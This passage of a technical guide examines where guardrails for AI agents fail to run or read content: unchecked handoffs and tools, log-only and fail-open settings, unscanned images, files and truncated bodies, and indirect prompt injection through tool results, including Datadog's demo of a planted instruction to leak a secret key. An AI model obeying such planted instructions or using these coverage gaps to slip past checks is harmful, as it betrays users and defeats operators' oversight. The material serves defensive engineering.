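A hook in an agent framework, like a policy on a gateway, can fail to run on some traffic, because the framework decides when the hook runs. As the previous section described, OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the last, and tool guardrails only on the functions they are attached to, so parts of a run can go unchecked.

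Suppose a careful developer builds the invoice job from an intake agent, a records agent and a reply agent, and gives each an input guardrail and an output guardrail. The developer also puts tool guardrails on the supplier lookup because it returns text from outside.

| Step | What happens | Guardrail that runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's instruction reaches the intake agent | Intake agent's input guardrail |
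| 2 | The intake agent hands the conversation to the records agent | None |
| 3 | The records agent calls the supplier lookup and gets the record | Tool guardrails, before and after the call |
| 4 | The records agent searches the web with a hosted tool | None |
| 5 | The records agent unpacks an attachment with the built-in shell tool | None |
| 6 | The records agent hands its findings to the reply agent | None |
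| 7 | The reply agent sends an email with a custom mail tool | None |
| 8 | The reply agent writes the final answer | Reply agent's output guardrail |

Five of the eight steps have no check. The developer put six guardrails on agents, but four never run: the intake agent's output guardrail, both of the records agent's guardrails, and the reply agent's input guardrail. The framework accepts all six without an error or warning.

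Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 go unchecked because tool guardrails do not run on handoffs, hosted tools or built-in tools. According to *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's SDK guide, as of May 2026 the SDK also did not let developers attach tool guardrails directly to an agent that another agent uses as a tool.

In August 2026, Arcjet reported that OpenAI's guide now also listed tools from local MCP servers as covered, if the developer configures guardrails for them. Handoffs, hosted tools and the built-in tools were still not covered. Arcjet sells a competing guard, but here it is summarising OpenAI's text and reporting an improvement in the rival product.

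Step 7 is the easiest to repair and probably the most urgent. The developer can attach a guardrail to the mail tool to check the recipient and message before the email is sent. The output guardrail at step 8 runs too late to stop it. For step 5, the developer can require human approval, which OpenAI recommends for shell commands among other actions. For the handoffs at steps 2 and 6, a model gateway can read the conversation in the next agent's request. The hosted search at step 4 is the hardest to repair, for the reasons given in the previous section.

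The table also describes only one run. The model decides whether to hand over, so the last agent can differ between runs. If the intake agent answers a simple question itself, its output guardrail runs. A developer who tests with simple questions will see the guardrail work, but it will not run on the longer jobs in which agents read outside material.

Different checks can also run at different points. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library sets up checks for agents built with the SDK. According to its October 2025 documentation, the library ran prompt-injection detection before and after each tool call, but ran its other checks, such as the one for personal data, only on the agent's input and output. If an operator turned on the personal-data check, it would therefore not have run on the mail tool's arguments.

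### Checks that run without stopping anything

Even when a guardrail runs on the right message, it blocks nothing if it is in log-only mode. Many operators start a new guardrail in this mode to learn how often it raises false alarms before they let it block real work. Traffic is left unprotected if they forget to switch the guardrail to blocking, or if they switch it on most routes but miss one.

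A setting's name doesn't always show whether it blocks traffic. In Portkey, an asynchronous guardrail observes and logs traffic without blocking it. A synchronous guardrail makes the request wait for the verdict, but stops a request that fails the check only if the operator has also set the guardrail to deny. Portkey then returns status code 446. Without that setting, it lets the failed request through and returns code 246, so an operator can count the 246 codes to measure how much flagged traffic passes. This doesn't work for an asynchronous guardrail, because the program gets the provider's ordinary codes.

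Modes can also differ between input and output. For OpenAI moderation in agentgateway, the operator chooses separately whether to block or only score each one, and the example in the release notes blocks the input and scores the output. In Portkey, output guardrails on streamed replies report but never block.

In log-only mode, LiteLLM by default scans both the request and the response after the call has finished. If the request scan fails, or gives a verdict that would have blocked the call, LiteLLM skips the response scan. This mode blocks nothing, so the model has still answered the request. The operator therefore has no verdict on the replies to requests that looked dangerous, and those replies would show whether an attempted prompt injection had worked. The setting `logging_only_continue_on_input_failure` makes LiteLLM scan these replies too, and operators who use the log to decide whether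 to turn on blocking would benefit from setting it.

A guardrail that calls a second model may take a noticeable time, so developers often run it alongside the main work. The Agents SDK does this by default for input guardrails. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail rejects the input. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the model wait for the check. OpenAI's sample code includes this setting, so developers who copy it get a blocking check, while those who write their own guardrail and omit the option get a parallel one.

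LiteLLM's `during_call` mode also runs the check in parallel with the model call, but it holds back the model's response until the check has finished. If the request contains an instruction that would lead the model to send an email, the check can still prevent it, because the agent never receives the tool call. The check cannot keep confidential data in the request from the provider, which has the data from the start. To prevent that, the operator needs LiteLLM's `pre_call` mode, which checks the request before the gateway forwards it. The SDK's parallel mode guarantees neither protection, although a fast guardrail will often finish before a slow model has chosen its first tool.

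**Fail-open defaults.** The service behind a guardrail may be offline, time out or reject requests because it has received too many. The guardrail then either *fails open*, letting the content through, or *fails closed*, blocking it. Operators often don't choose which, because the behaviour follows from how someone wrote a rule.

Guan gives an example from agentgateway, where an operator can write an authorisation rule as Deny, Allow or Require. A Deny rule refuses a request only if its condition is true, so it doesn't refuse when the gateway can't evaluate the condition, for instance because the message was too large to read in full. The documentation therefore recommends Allow or Require where a failed evaluation must block the request. An earlier edition of agentgateway's *Release notes* explains that every Require rule has to match before a request may proceed, so a failed evaluation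 stops the request. The rules "refuse if the message contains an account number" and "require that it contains none" can thus look like the same policy but behave differently when the gateway can't evaluate their conditions.

A check can also be skipped because the information it examines is missing. Before version 1.5, agentgateway compared a login token's issuer and intended audience with the operator's settings only if the token included those fields, so a token without them passed. The gateway now requires both fields if the operator has configured them.

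Integrations within one product can differ too. LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails*, which documents one vendor integration, says that the gateway logs an error and raises an exception when the vendor's service fails or rate-limits requests. The gateway also records a separate status for a guardrail that did not respond, so an operator can distinguish an outage from a clean verdict. OpenAI recommends failing closed when a reviewer of sensitive cybersecurity actions times out or becomes unavailable. Failing closed means that a guardrail outage also stops the agent, so someone under pressure to keep a service running may switch the guardrail to fail open and never switch it back.

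### The Copilot incident of early 2026

An operator can find most of the gaps above by reading documentation closely. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat had one that no customer could have found that way. Copilot Chat uses an employee's email and files to answer questions. A company can label sensitive items "Confidential" and set a *data loss prevention* policy, a rule that prevents Copilot from accessing items with that label.

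The policy did not work for emails in Sent Items and Drafts. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February 2026, which attributes the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

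A Microsoft spokesperson also confirmed the incident to ITPro, as reported in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, saying that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and that were stored in those folders in Outlook desktop. The spokesperson said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That limits the harm, since Copilot was summarising people's own drafts and sent messages for them. The policy's failure still matters, because a company that excludes labelled emails from Copilot wants to stop an AI system from processing them at all, whoever is asking. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably included whole threads, which would have exposed other people's words to Copilot too, but this is the outlet's inference.

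The labels were correct, and the policy was on and protected the other folders. The failure therefore resembles an endpoint without guardrails, except that the unprotected places were mail folders and Microsoft had not meant to exempt them. Office 365 IT Pros notes that it was unclear whether the fault had always existed or a software change had introduced it.

A simple test would have caught the fault. The Office 365 IT Pros article describes sending a message with the Confidential label about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The article argues that Microsoft should have run such a test before release, because confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items. A customer could also have run it, once for each folder.

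## What goes unseen when only prompts and replies are checked, not tool calls and results?

In a chat application, the conversation consists of the user's prompts and the model's replies, so a guardrail that reads both reads all of it. Some guardrails for agents still read only prompts and replies by default. In the invoice example from the first section, the prompt is the employee's instruction and the reply is the final answer. Between the two, the agent looks up the supplier, receives the record and sends an email, and a guardrail designed for chat may not read any of these steps.

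### Actions before the reply, and text from strangers

Tool arguments take effect when the tool runs, so a check on the final answer comes too late to stop an email that the mail tool has already sent. This harm doesn't require an attacker. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, an undated guide from a gateway vendor, gives the example of a coding agent that invents a shell command to delete files and runs it through an MCP tool.

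Tool results also carry risk, because they often contain text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. In *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider puts an instruction in material that the agent will retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a database record, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Checking the prompt can catch direct prompt injection, where the person typing the prompt writes the instruction, but it misses the indirect form because the instruction arrives later, in a tool result.

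Datadog built a demonstration of indirect injection in which an agent reads an issue, a ticket in a software project's tracker. The user's prompt is harmless, but the issue contains a hidden instruction to call a second tool, which returns a dummy secret key, and to include the key in the reply. A guardrail that checks only the prompt would find nothing harmful. A guardrail on the reply might recognise the key, but if the instruction had been to email the key to someone instead, the reply could have looked normal. A check on the tool result could catch the instruction before the model reads it, and a check on the tool call could block the request for the key.

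If nothing checks what an agent writes to long-term memory, an instruction from one tool result could enter that memory and influence a later run in which every tool result is clean. Fngi (2026), in the Chinese-language tutorial *Day 23｜Agent 工具呼叫護欄*, recommends checking everything an agent writes to memory. To save money, Fngi checks what the agent reads back only if the memory's source is untrusted, for example because several users share it.

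### AWS's three checkpoints

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks the prompt before a model runs and the response afterwards. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, an undated post on the company's security blog, explains that these checks run at the *model boundary*. An administrator can make guardrails mandatory for every model call in an account, but this doesn't add a check to the tool calls.

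AWS describes four consequences. Tools run with arguments that nobody has checked for personal data or forbidden content. Outside data can influence the agent before a model-level guardrail evaluates it. Inaccurate material can skew the agent's advice on matters such as loans or health care, even if it contains no instruction. Where several agents work together, one can pass bad content to the next through the tool layer. A content guardrail will probably help least with inaccurate material, because a wrong interest rate looks much like a correct one.

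As the invoice example showed, tool calls and tool results normally cross the model boundary too, so AWS's further conclusion that tool data never passes through model-level checks is too strong as a general statement. But a guardrail at that boundary may not read this data, which leaves a content gap there. There is also a path gap wherever data goes from one tool to another without passing through the model. Bedrock's *input tagging* can produce the same content gap. It lets an operator mark which parts of a prompt the guardrail should evaluate, so that it can skip trusted text. If the operator marks only the user's words, the guardrail also skips the tool results in the same request.

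To close the gap, AWS adds three checkpoints, using hooks in its agent framework, the Strands Agents SDK:

1. Before the run, a hook checks the incoming message. If the guardrail objects, the hook replaces the conversation with a notice that it has blocked the request.
2. Before a tool call, a hook checks the arguments and can cancel the call.
3. After a tool call, a hook checks the result and can replace it with an error message.

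AWS suggests a full guardrail at the first checkpoint and a lighter check at the second, such as a pattern match or tool-specific rules. At the third, it recommends checking for unwanted content in the results of tools that return outside data.

The post's labels for the checkpoints are slightly misleading. AWS says the first covers data from users, MCP servers and other agents, but its hook runs at the start, so anything the agent fetches during the run reaches the third checkpoint instead. AWS calls the third "outbound", but in the sample code it checks tool results on their way into the agent. None of the three checkpoints inspects the final answer, so that check still depends on the model-level guardrail. The sample creates its model with only a name and a region, so a developer who copies it needs to make sure that a model-level guardrail also applies.

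### Seven points in the agent's loop

Tallam's five-plane architecture divides the agent's loop into seven *mediation points*, where a system can observe the agent and intervene. The table shows where they fall in the invoice example and compares them with AWS's sample.

| Mediation point | In the invoice example | AWS's sample hook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan formation | The model settles on a lookup followed by an email | No check |
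| 2. Context retrieval | The agent gathers documents or search results to consult | No separate check |
| 3. Tool selection | The model chooses the mail tool | Before the tool call |
| 4. Argument generation | The model writes the recipient and the message | Before the tool call |
| 5. Action commit | The call leaves the agent for the mail tool | Before the tool call |
| 6. Output return | The supplier's record comes back | After the tool call |
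| 7. Audit emission | The system seals its record of the action | No check |

AWS's second checkpoint covers three of these points, because the model has already chosen the tool and written the arguments by the time the hook runs. This loses little, because the hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can still cancel the call. Tallam describes action commit as the last point where a system can stop an action without having to undo it, and notes that nobody can unsend an email. Tallam has no separate point for the user's instruction, which AWS checks first.

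The larger difference is at plan formation, which Tallam considers the most powerful of the seven. A check there can judge a whole sequence of actions before any of it runs. It might allow an agent to read a confidential record or to email an outsider, but not to do one after the other. A guardrail that reads each message separately would approve both steps. Tallam acknowledges that most current agent software offers the least explicit hook at this point. In a simple loop, the plan may exist only in the text the model is about to generate, so an inspector has nothing to read. It would be more practical to record what the agent has read during the session and apply the restriction when it tries to send the email.

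Tallam's architecture also handles indirect prompt injection differently, by limiting the agent's authority instead of trying to recognise the planted instruction. In Datadog's demonstration, it would refuse the call for the secret key if the user's task did not entitle the agent to that key, however persuasive the text in the issue was. This is a strong defence against actions the agent has no right to take. It is weaker when the instruction misuses a right the agent needs, such as by having it email a false account number to the accounts department. Checking the tool result would still be useful there.

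An operator may need inspectors in more than one place to cover all these points. agentgateway (2026), in a post about Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, lists eight points at which the toolkit can run a policy. A gateway can cover four of them: before and after each model call, and before and after each tool call. Checks at the other four have to run elsewhere. Those points are the start and end of the session, the arrival of the request, and the finished response to the user.

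Separate inspectors may also lack context they need to make a decision. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines* (2026), a report on a gateway vendor's announcement, points out that a proxy for MCP traffic has the tool call but not the conversation behind it, so it can't check whether the employee asked for an email to that address. AWS's sample hook runs inside the agent, where more of the conversation is available, but before a tool call it checks only the tool's name and arguments.

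### Reading the sample hook

AWS published the hook's code in full, so readers can check its coverage for themselves. Each of the three checks selects some text and sends it to Bedrock Guardrails, which returns a verdict. Coverage therefore depends on how the code selects that text. Because the hook is a short example for developers to build on, any text it doesn't submit is a limit of the sample, not a flaw in the service.

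The check before the run submits each block of text in the latest user message. It doesn't submit earlier messages or any images in the latest one.

The check before a tool call goes through the top-level arguments and submits those that are strings. Here is an invented call to a mail tool:

```json
{
  "to": ["accounts@example.com"],
  "subject": "Invoice 1182",
  "message": {
    "body": "The amounts agree, but the account number differs.",
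    "attachments": ["invoice-1182.pdf"]
  },
  "priority": 2
}
```

The hook submits only the subject. It leaves out the recipient, which is inside a list; the body and the attachment's name, which are inside an object; and the priority, which is a number. The guardrail therefore doesn't receive the recipient or the body, the two fields the operator would probably care about most.

If the tool's developer had defined the recipient, subject and body as three plain strings, the same hook would have submitted all of them. Coverage therefore depends on the format of each tool's arguments. Another team or an outside company may control that format and could change it without anyone editing the hook. The problem doesn't appear in AWS's own example because each of its two tools takes a single string (a search query for one and a customer number for the other), so a developer who tests the hook with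 those tools will find that it reads every argument.

The check after a tool call joins the text blocks from the result and submits them together, skipping blocks without text, such as images and structured data. It labels the text as output, so the service applies the guardrail's output policies. If an operator has configured a detector for planted instructions only on input, the detector will not run on tool results, which is where indirect injection arrives. Fngi recommends treating a tool result as outside input and running the input checks on it before adding it to the model's context. A developer could do this in AWS's sample by changing the label from output to input, after confirming that the input policies suit tool results.

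The hook applies to every tool unless it is given a list of tool names, which restricts it to those tools. AWS uses such lists to give web search and customer data separate guardrails, which is sensible because they carry different risks. However, if someone later adds a mail tool, neither hook checks its calls or results. The list doesn't affect the check before the run, so with two hooks installed, both guardrails check every user message.

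### The parts of an MCP tool result

The gap in reading results matters more for MCP tools, whose results can contain much besides text. The table lists the parts that the July 2026 revision allows and shows which ones a check would read if, like AWS's sample, it read only blocks with their own text field.

| Part of the result | What it holds | Does the text-only check read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words for the model | Yes |
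| Image | An encoded picture | No |
| Audio | An encoded recording | No |
| Resource link | The address of further material | No |
| Embedded resource | The content of a file or record, as text or encoded data | No, even if it is text, because the text is one level down |
| Structured data | JSON values in a field outside the list of blocks | No |

The table covers results that reach the check in the protocol's own format. An agent framework may convert a result first, for example by turning an embedded text file into an ordinary text block, which the check would then read. A server may also repeat its structured data as text. The check then reads the copy, which is enough only if the copy matches the original or the model receives only the copy.

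A developer who wants to extend the sample to everything the agent can send or receive would need to account for the following:

- Strings at any depth in the arguments, including those inside lists and objects, and field names if the model can choose them.
- Numbers and true/false values. A text guardrail has little use for these, but a rule can check them. In Fngi's example, a tool for transferring money accepts at most 100,000 per transfer, pays only into accounts on an approved list, and needs human confirmation above 50,000.
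- All text in the result, including structured data, embedded resources, and the addresses and descriptions of links.
- Images, audio and other encoded data, which need a different kind of check.
- Tools that someone adds after installing the hook.
- Any kind of content that the code does not recognise.

The safest default is to refuse unrecognised content, because a later revision of the protocol could add a part that did not exist when the developer wrote the check. The sample instead lets through anything it doesn't recognise.

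Once the code has found the strings, the developer must decide whether to check them separately or together. Fngi checks each one separately, arguing that a detector given a whole JSON document may miss a planted sentence among the brackets, quotation marks and field names. ai-tool-guard's *Guards*, the documentation for a small library, describes a detector that joins every string value in a tool's arguments into one text. This removes most of the punctuation Fngi is concerned about and includes nested values that AWS's sample skips. It also keeps together a sentence that runs across two fields, which separate checks would split. But a planted instruction may still be a small part of a long text. Checking each string and then the joined text would cover both cases, but it would require more checks and probably produce more false alarms.

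### How defaults differ, and how they have moved

agentgateway shows how recently tool content became something an operator could ask a guardrail to inspect. Version 1.5 introduced a setting called `scope`, with separate values for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), ordinary messages, tool input and tool output. According to agentgateway, tool content was opt-in, and only the guard based on regular expressions, or text patterns, supported the new setting. A pattern can find an account number in a supplier's record, but it is poorly suited to detecting an instruction that an outsider could word in many ways.

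By 23 October 2026, agentgateway's *About guardrails* listed Bedrock's guardrails as a second type that could read tool content. The gateway rejected any configuration that tried to apply OpenAI moderation, Google's Model Armor or an operator's own external check to that content. By default, a guard on requests still read the system prompt and messages, and a guard on responses still read only messages. The documentation warned that a Social Security number in a tool result would reach the provider unmasked.

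Changing a guard's scope can also create a new gap, because the values an operator lists replace the default. A guard set to read tool output stops reading messages unless the operator lists those as well. Some model interfaces carry all of a tool's arguments as one JSON string, and a masking pattern that matches across the string's punctuation can leave arguments that the provider can't parse. agentgateway recommends masking tool results instead, or writing a pattern that matches only a value.

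The default may since have changed. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners*, a product directory updated on 9 November 2026, reports that version 1.7.0, released on 27 October, makes prompt guards inspect tool outputs by default. The project's release notes for version 1.6 list no such change. The directory is a secondary source and its summary mentions tool outputs but not tool inputs, so an operator who upgrades should test both. The simplest test is to leave the scope unset and have a tool return a harmless marker that the guard should catch.

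Improvements elsewhere in a product can increase the amount of content that a text-only check misses. In version 1.6, agentgateway began to keep images in tool results when it converts requests between Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats. The model now receives those images, but a guard that reads only text does not inspect them.

A guardrail can also miss tool results if it reads only some of the messages in a request. As of 28 October 2026, Portkey's input guardrails evaluate only the last message. This makes sense in a chat, where each request usually adds one message and the gateway has already checked the earlier ones, but an agent can add several messages at once. If an agent looks up two suppliers and sends both results as separate messages in one request, the first result is never the last message, so the input guardrails never evaluate it. The same happens to a tool result followed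 by a new user message in the same request. Portkey says it treats the arguments of a tool call as text for its checks, but it doesn't say on its guardrail coverage page how it treats a tool result, even when the result is the last message.

TrueFoundry's guardrails read the whole conversation by default. An operator can limit them to the last message or to a chosen number of recent messages. TrueFoundry recommends the second option for agents because a single request may add several tool results. Its separate guardrails for MCP tools ignore this limit and always read the full arguments and result. TrueFoundry removes the system prompt before sending content to a guardrail, with an exception for one outside vendor, so its model guardrails will not check retrieved documents that a developer puts in the system prompt. Agentgateway reads the system prompt by default.

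A setting's name can make coverage look wider than it is. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the undated documentation for an agent-building product, lists four points at which a guardrail can run: on input, on output, on a tool call and on a tool result. It also describes an option called "Both", which means input and output, so an operator who chooses it has no check on tool calls or tool results.

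A product may also read tool results with a weaker check than it uses elsewhere. cdot65, the developer of a community plugin for the security scanner AIRS, documents separate handlers for outgoing messages and tool results. Before the agent sends a message, the plugin submits the full text to the scanner. When a tool returns a result, the plugin applies only local text patterns, although it can also consult an earlier scan for signs of confidential data. The handler for tool results is synchronous, which may be why it doesn't call an outside service. An operator who asks whether the plugin covers tool results would be told that it does, but the patterns look for data to mask, such as account numbers, and can't be relied on to find a planted instruction.

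### What a measurement has to show

AWS, TrueFoundry and agentgateway explain in their guides where their tool checks run, but give no figures for how many attacks the checks stop or how many harmless results they block. Datadog's demonstration covers only one attack, so it can show whether a guardrail in a given position can catch that attack, but it can't provide a success rate. That attack is also easier to catch than one that sends the secret key elsewhere, because the key appears in the reply.

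A better test would run the same tasks with and without planted instructions, and with and without a check on tool results. It would report how often the agent follows the planted instruction and how often it finishes the user's task. Tallam proposes basing the attacks in such an evaluation on AgentDojo, a benchmark with email, banking and travel tasks. Measuring completed tasks matters because a check that blocked every tool result would stop every indirect injection but make the agent useless.

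False alarms need particular attention because a guardrail has many more chances to raise one with an agent than in a chat. TrueFoundry points out that a chain of five tools has five chances to leak a secret, and it runs its guardrails on each call separately. Each check can also raise a false alarm. For example, a detector might wrongly flag one harmless string in a thousand. If an agent receives five tool results with 40 strings each, and the guardrail checks every string separately, it makes 200 checks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With one check per result and the same error rate, it would be about 0.5%, although longer texts may well have a higher error rate. A vendor's false-alarm rate per check is therefore a poor guide to how often the guardrail will interrupt an agent's work.

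A log-only trial lets an operator estimate from real traffic how often a check would interrupt work. Even in agentgateway's log-only mode, `Audit`, the gateway rejects traffic by default if the check relies on an outside service and that service fails, because it treats an error differently from a verdict. If the trial must not interrupt anyone, the operator has to set the guard to fail open for that period. The log shows how often the check would have stopped harmless work, but not which planted instructions it missed, so the operator still needs test cases with known attacks.

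## What happens to images, files and bodies too large to read?

An operator can put a guardrail on every tool call and tool result and still send the model material that no inspector has read. The guardrail may be unable to parse the format, or it may extract different text from a file than the model does. The message may contain only a reference to a file stored elsewhere, or it may be longer than the part the inspector keeps in memory. All four are content gaps, because the message does pass the inspection point.

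### Formats the guardrail cannot parse

Most guardrails take a piece of text and return a verdict. When a message mixes text with an image, the gateway sends only the text to the guardrail and forwards the whole message if the text passes. As of 28 October 2026, Portkey worked this way and did not evaluate images, whether the message contained the image itself or its web address. If the employee in purchasing adds a photograph of the supplier's letter to a typed instruction, Portkey checks the instruction and the model reads both. The log then shows a passed check that covers only the instruction.

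Submitting the encoded file as text would not help, because a text detector does not find account numbers or planted instructions in base64. Google Cloud's undated *Model Armor overview* lists base64 among the encodings that Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, does not decode. A gateway therefore has to recognise the attachment, decode it and send the original file to a service that can open it. LiteLLM has done this for documents since version 1.92.0. It determines the file type from the message or the file name, and submits PDF, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, CSV and plain text files to Model Armor.

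Services that open files differ in what they accept. The table below draws on Google's overview, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* and Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails*.

| Service | Formats | Limits and conditions | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | Images: JPEG, PNG, BMP. Documents: PDF, CSV, TXT, Word, PowerPoint, Excel | 4 MB per file or image; one image per request through the standard screening methods | Undated; Google announced the 4 MB limit for files on 27 September 2025 |
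| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (image filter) | Images: PNG, JPEG | 4 MB per image; 20 images per request; 8,000 by 8,000 pixels | Undated |
| Oracle OCI Generative AI Guardrails (image moderation) | Images: JPEG, PNG, WebP | The program must request system version 1.1.0 and turn on content moderation | Undated; describes system version 1.1.0 |

A service may read only part of a file in an accepted format. When an image contains text, Bedrock's filter evaluates only the first 100 words. In the scan of the supplier's letter, the letterhead, address and polite opening could take up most of those words before the account number appears. The filter would not check for the number anyway, because its categories are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks.

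AWS offers the prompt-attack category for images in only four regions: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In the preview regions, which include London and Mumbai, the image filter covers only the first four categories, so it does not check for planted instructions. AWS enables only text checks by default, so operators have to turn on image checks themselves.

Model Armor extracts the text of a PDF but does not screen images inside files. Many PDF invoices are scans that store each page as an image. Model Armor would accept such an invoice but extract no text from it, unless the scanner had also added a text layer. Its standard methods also don't screen an image that is submitted with text, which is how images normally reach a model. A gateway would have to submit the text and each image separately.

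For plain text, the limit on length matters more than the limit on file size. One undated edition of Google Cloud's quota page lists a limit of 10,000 tokens for the prompt-injection filter. Another edition lists 65,536 tokens and also applies the limit to text extracted from files. Google counts a token as about four characters, so these limits are about 40,000 and 262,000 characters. A 4 MB text file holds about four million characters, so it can meet the size limit and still be about 100 times as long as the lower token limit allows, or 15 times as long as the higher one allows.

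Model Armor reports when it has not read everything. According to its July 2025 release notes, most of its filters return `MATCH_FOUND` if they find something malicious in an overlong text and `SKIP_DETECTION` if they don't. The sensitive data filter returns `SKIP_DETECTION` for any text over its limit. A program that checks only for `MATCH_FOUND` will treat skipped text as clean.

Coverage also depends on what the gateway submits. LiteLLM sends documents to Model Armor but lets images through unscanned, although Model Armor can screen some images. Bifrost, another model gateway, submits PNG and JPEG images to Bedrock Guardrails if the operator turns on `images_enabled`, but does not submit PDFs or other file attachments, according to its undated documentation. An operator who reads only the service's list of formats would overestimate what LiteLLM's integration covers, and the gateway's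 list does not mention Bedrock's 100-word limit.

### Files sent by reference, and files converted twice

A program that uses the same file repeatedly can upload it once. The provider stores the file and returns an identifier, which later requests include instead of the file. With some providers, the program can instead send a web address from which the provider fetches the file. Google's guide to file input for the Gemini API advises developers to choose a method based on the file's size, where they keep the data and how often they use it. An agent sends the whole conversation with every request, so sending a reference instead of the file can avoid much repeated traffic.

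When a gateway receives only the address of a document, it can check whether the address belongs to a permitted site, but not what the document contains. *Usage considerations*, Cloudflare's documentation for the guardrails in its model gateway, gives the example of models that generate images, which may return the address of a picture instead of the picture itself. The guardrails evaluate the address as text but do not retrieve the picture. This comes from an undated edition of the documentation. The edition of 24 August 2026 does not mention it, which may only mean that the documentation was updated to match the product.

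A file that a program will later refer to by its identifier is best checked during upload, because that is when the whole file passes through the gateway. However, the upload may go through an endpoint without guardrails, as it does in Portkey. An operator who scans uploads can record the identifiers of the files that pass and refuse requests that refer to any others. This works as long as nobody can replace a stored file under the same identifier.

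A web address does not guarantee that the provider will receive the document the inspector read. The site may return a different document a second later, either because someone changed it or because the site treats visitors differently. The gateway could instead fetch the document, check it, and put that copy into the request in place of the address, so that the model receives exactly what the inspector read. This makes the request larger and creates a new risk, because outsiders may have chosen the addresses the gateway fetches. The operator has to prevent these fetches from reaching the company's internal systems.

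An inspector and a model can also receive different text from the same file, for example when the guardrail converts a document with one program and the provider converts it again with another. The inspector's verdict applies only to the text it extracted, so the safest arrangement is to convert the document once and give the inspector and the model the same text.

### The agentgateway body case

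Before a gateway can search the whole body of a web request, it has to *buffer* the body, or hold it in memory. Bodies can be very long, so gateways limit how much they buffer. In agentgateway, `maxBufferSize` sets this limit. Operators write rules in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions, and can refer to the body as `request.body`.

Guan found that before version 1.4.0, `request.body` contained only the first part of a body that exceeded the limit, with no sign that the rest was missing. The gateway still forwarded the complete body to the server. A rule that searched `request.body` for a forbidden value could therefore work correctly and still miss a value in the part that had been cut off.

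Ordinary traffic can exceed the limit too. Base64 makes a file a third larger, so a 1.5 MiB PDF fills a 2 MiB buffer on its own. A model request lists the conversation in order, so the newest content comes last. In a long run with attachments, the part beyond the limit could be the supplier's record the agent has just fetched, which no earlier check has read.

Version 1.4.0 of agentgateway gave the whole request body and its first part separate names. The project's *CEL reference* defines them as follows, and defines a matching pair for responses.

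| Name in a rule | If the body fits in the buffer | If the body exceeds the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| `request.body`, before 1.4.0 | Whole body | First part, without warning |
| `request.body`, since 1.4.0 | Whole body | Not available, so the expression fails |
| `request.bodyPrefix`, since 1.4.0 | Whole body | First part |

In the agentgateway 1.4.0-beta.1 changelog, one change stopped exposing an oversized body, and another made it available as a separate attribute. Some rules need only the first part of a body. Guan gives the example of a file signature, a fixed series of bytes at the start of a file that identifies its type. But a rule about a value that could appear anywhere in a JSON document needs the whole body.

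OSV's *GHSA-8qqm-fp2q-v734* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes a similar defect in the proxy Skipper, rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity. An oversized body could get past policies that refuse requests containing certain content, and an earlier fix had been incomplete. Skipper marks a shortened body with a field called `truncated_body`, and the advisory tells policy authors to check it. This relies more on policy authors than agentgateway's fix does, because a policy that ignores the field still runs on the incomplete text without an error.

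In web security, reading only the first part of a body can also be a documented default. According to Cloudflare's *Control request and response body buffering in Configuration Rules* (2026), the standard mode lets Cloudflare's web firewall and bot detection inspect the first part of the request body. An operator can instead have Cloudflare buffer the entire body, or turn off buffering and inspection. The first part may be enough to recognise many attacks on websites, but reading only that part works badly for agent traffic, because material from outsiders can appear anywhere in a long conversation.

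### Why a failed Deny rule lets the request through

An oversized request can still pass through the gateway when its body is unavailable for inspection. If the gateway cannot evaluate a rule's condition, a Deny rule lets the request through, while a Require rule stops it. agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* explains that the gateway treats a condition it cannot evaluate as false, and a Deny rule refuses a request only when its condition is true. An Allow rule likewise admits a request only when its condition is true, and once an operator has written any Allow rule, the gateway refuses requests that match none of them.

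Suppose the company wants to keep account numbers out of a particular server. The operator could write the policy in any of three ways, and all three would give the same results until a body exceeded the buffer. The table shows what happens in version 1.4.0 and later if the rule is the only one in force and uses `request.body`.

| Rule | Body contains an account number | Body contains none | Body exceeds the buffer |
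|---|---|---|---|
| Deny if the body contains an account number | Refused | Forwarded | Forwarded |
| Require that the body contains none | Refused | Forwarded | Refused |
| Allow if the body contains none | Refused | Forwarded | Refused |

Require and Allow rules behave differently once there is more than one rule. A request needs to match only one Allow rule, so if the operator adds a second Allow rule that admits everyone in the finance department, an oversized request from that department goes through. A condition that must always hold therefore belongs in a Require rule, which no Allow rule can override.

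Deny rules work this way for a practical reason. If a Deny rule that could not be evaluated refused the request, a rule that mentioned an optional field would block every request without that field. agentgateway's *Authorization* still advises against Deny rules for most purposes. For operators who need one, it recommends basing the rule on something every request has, such as its path.

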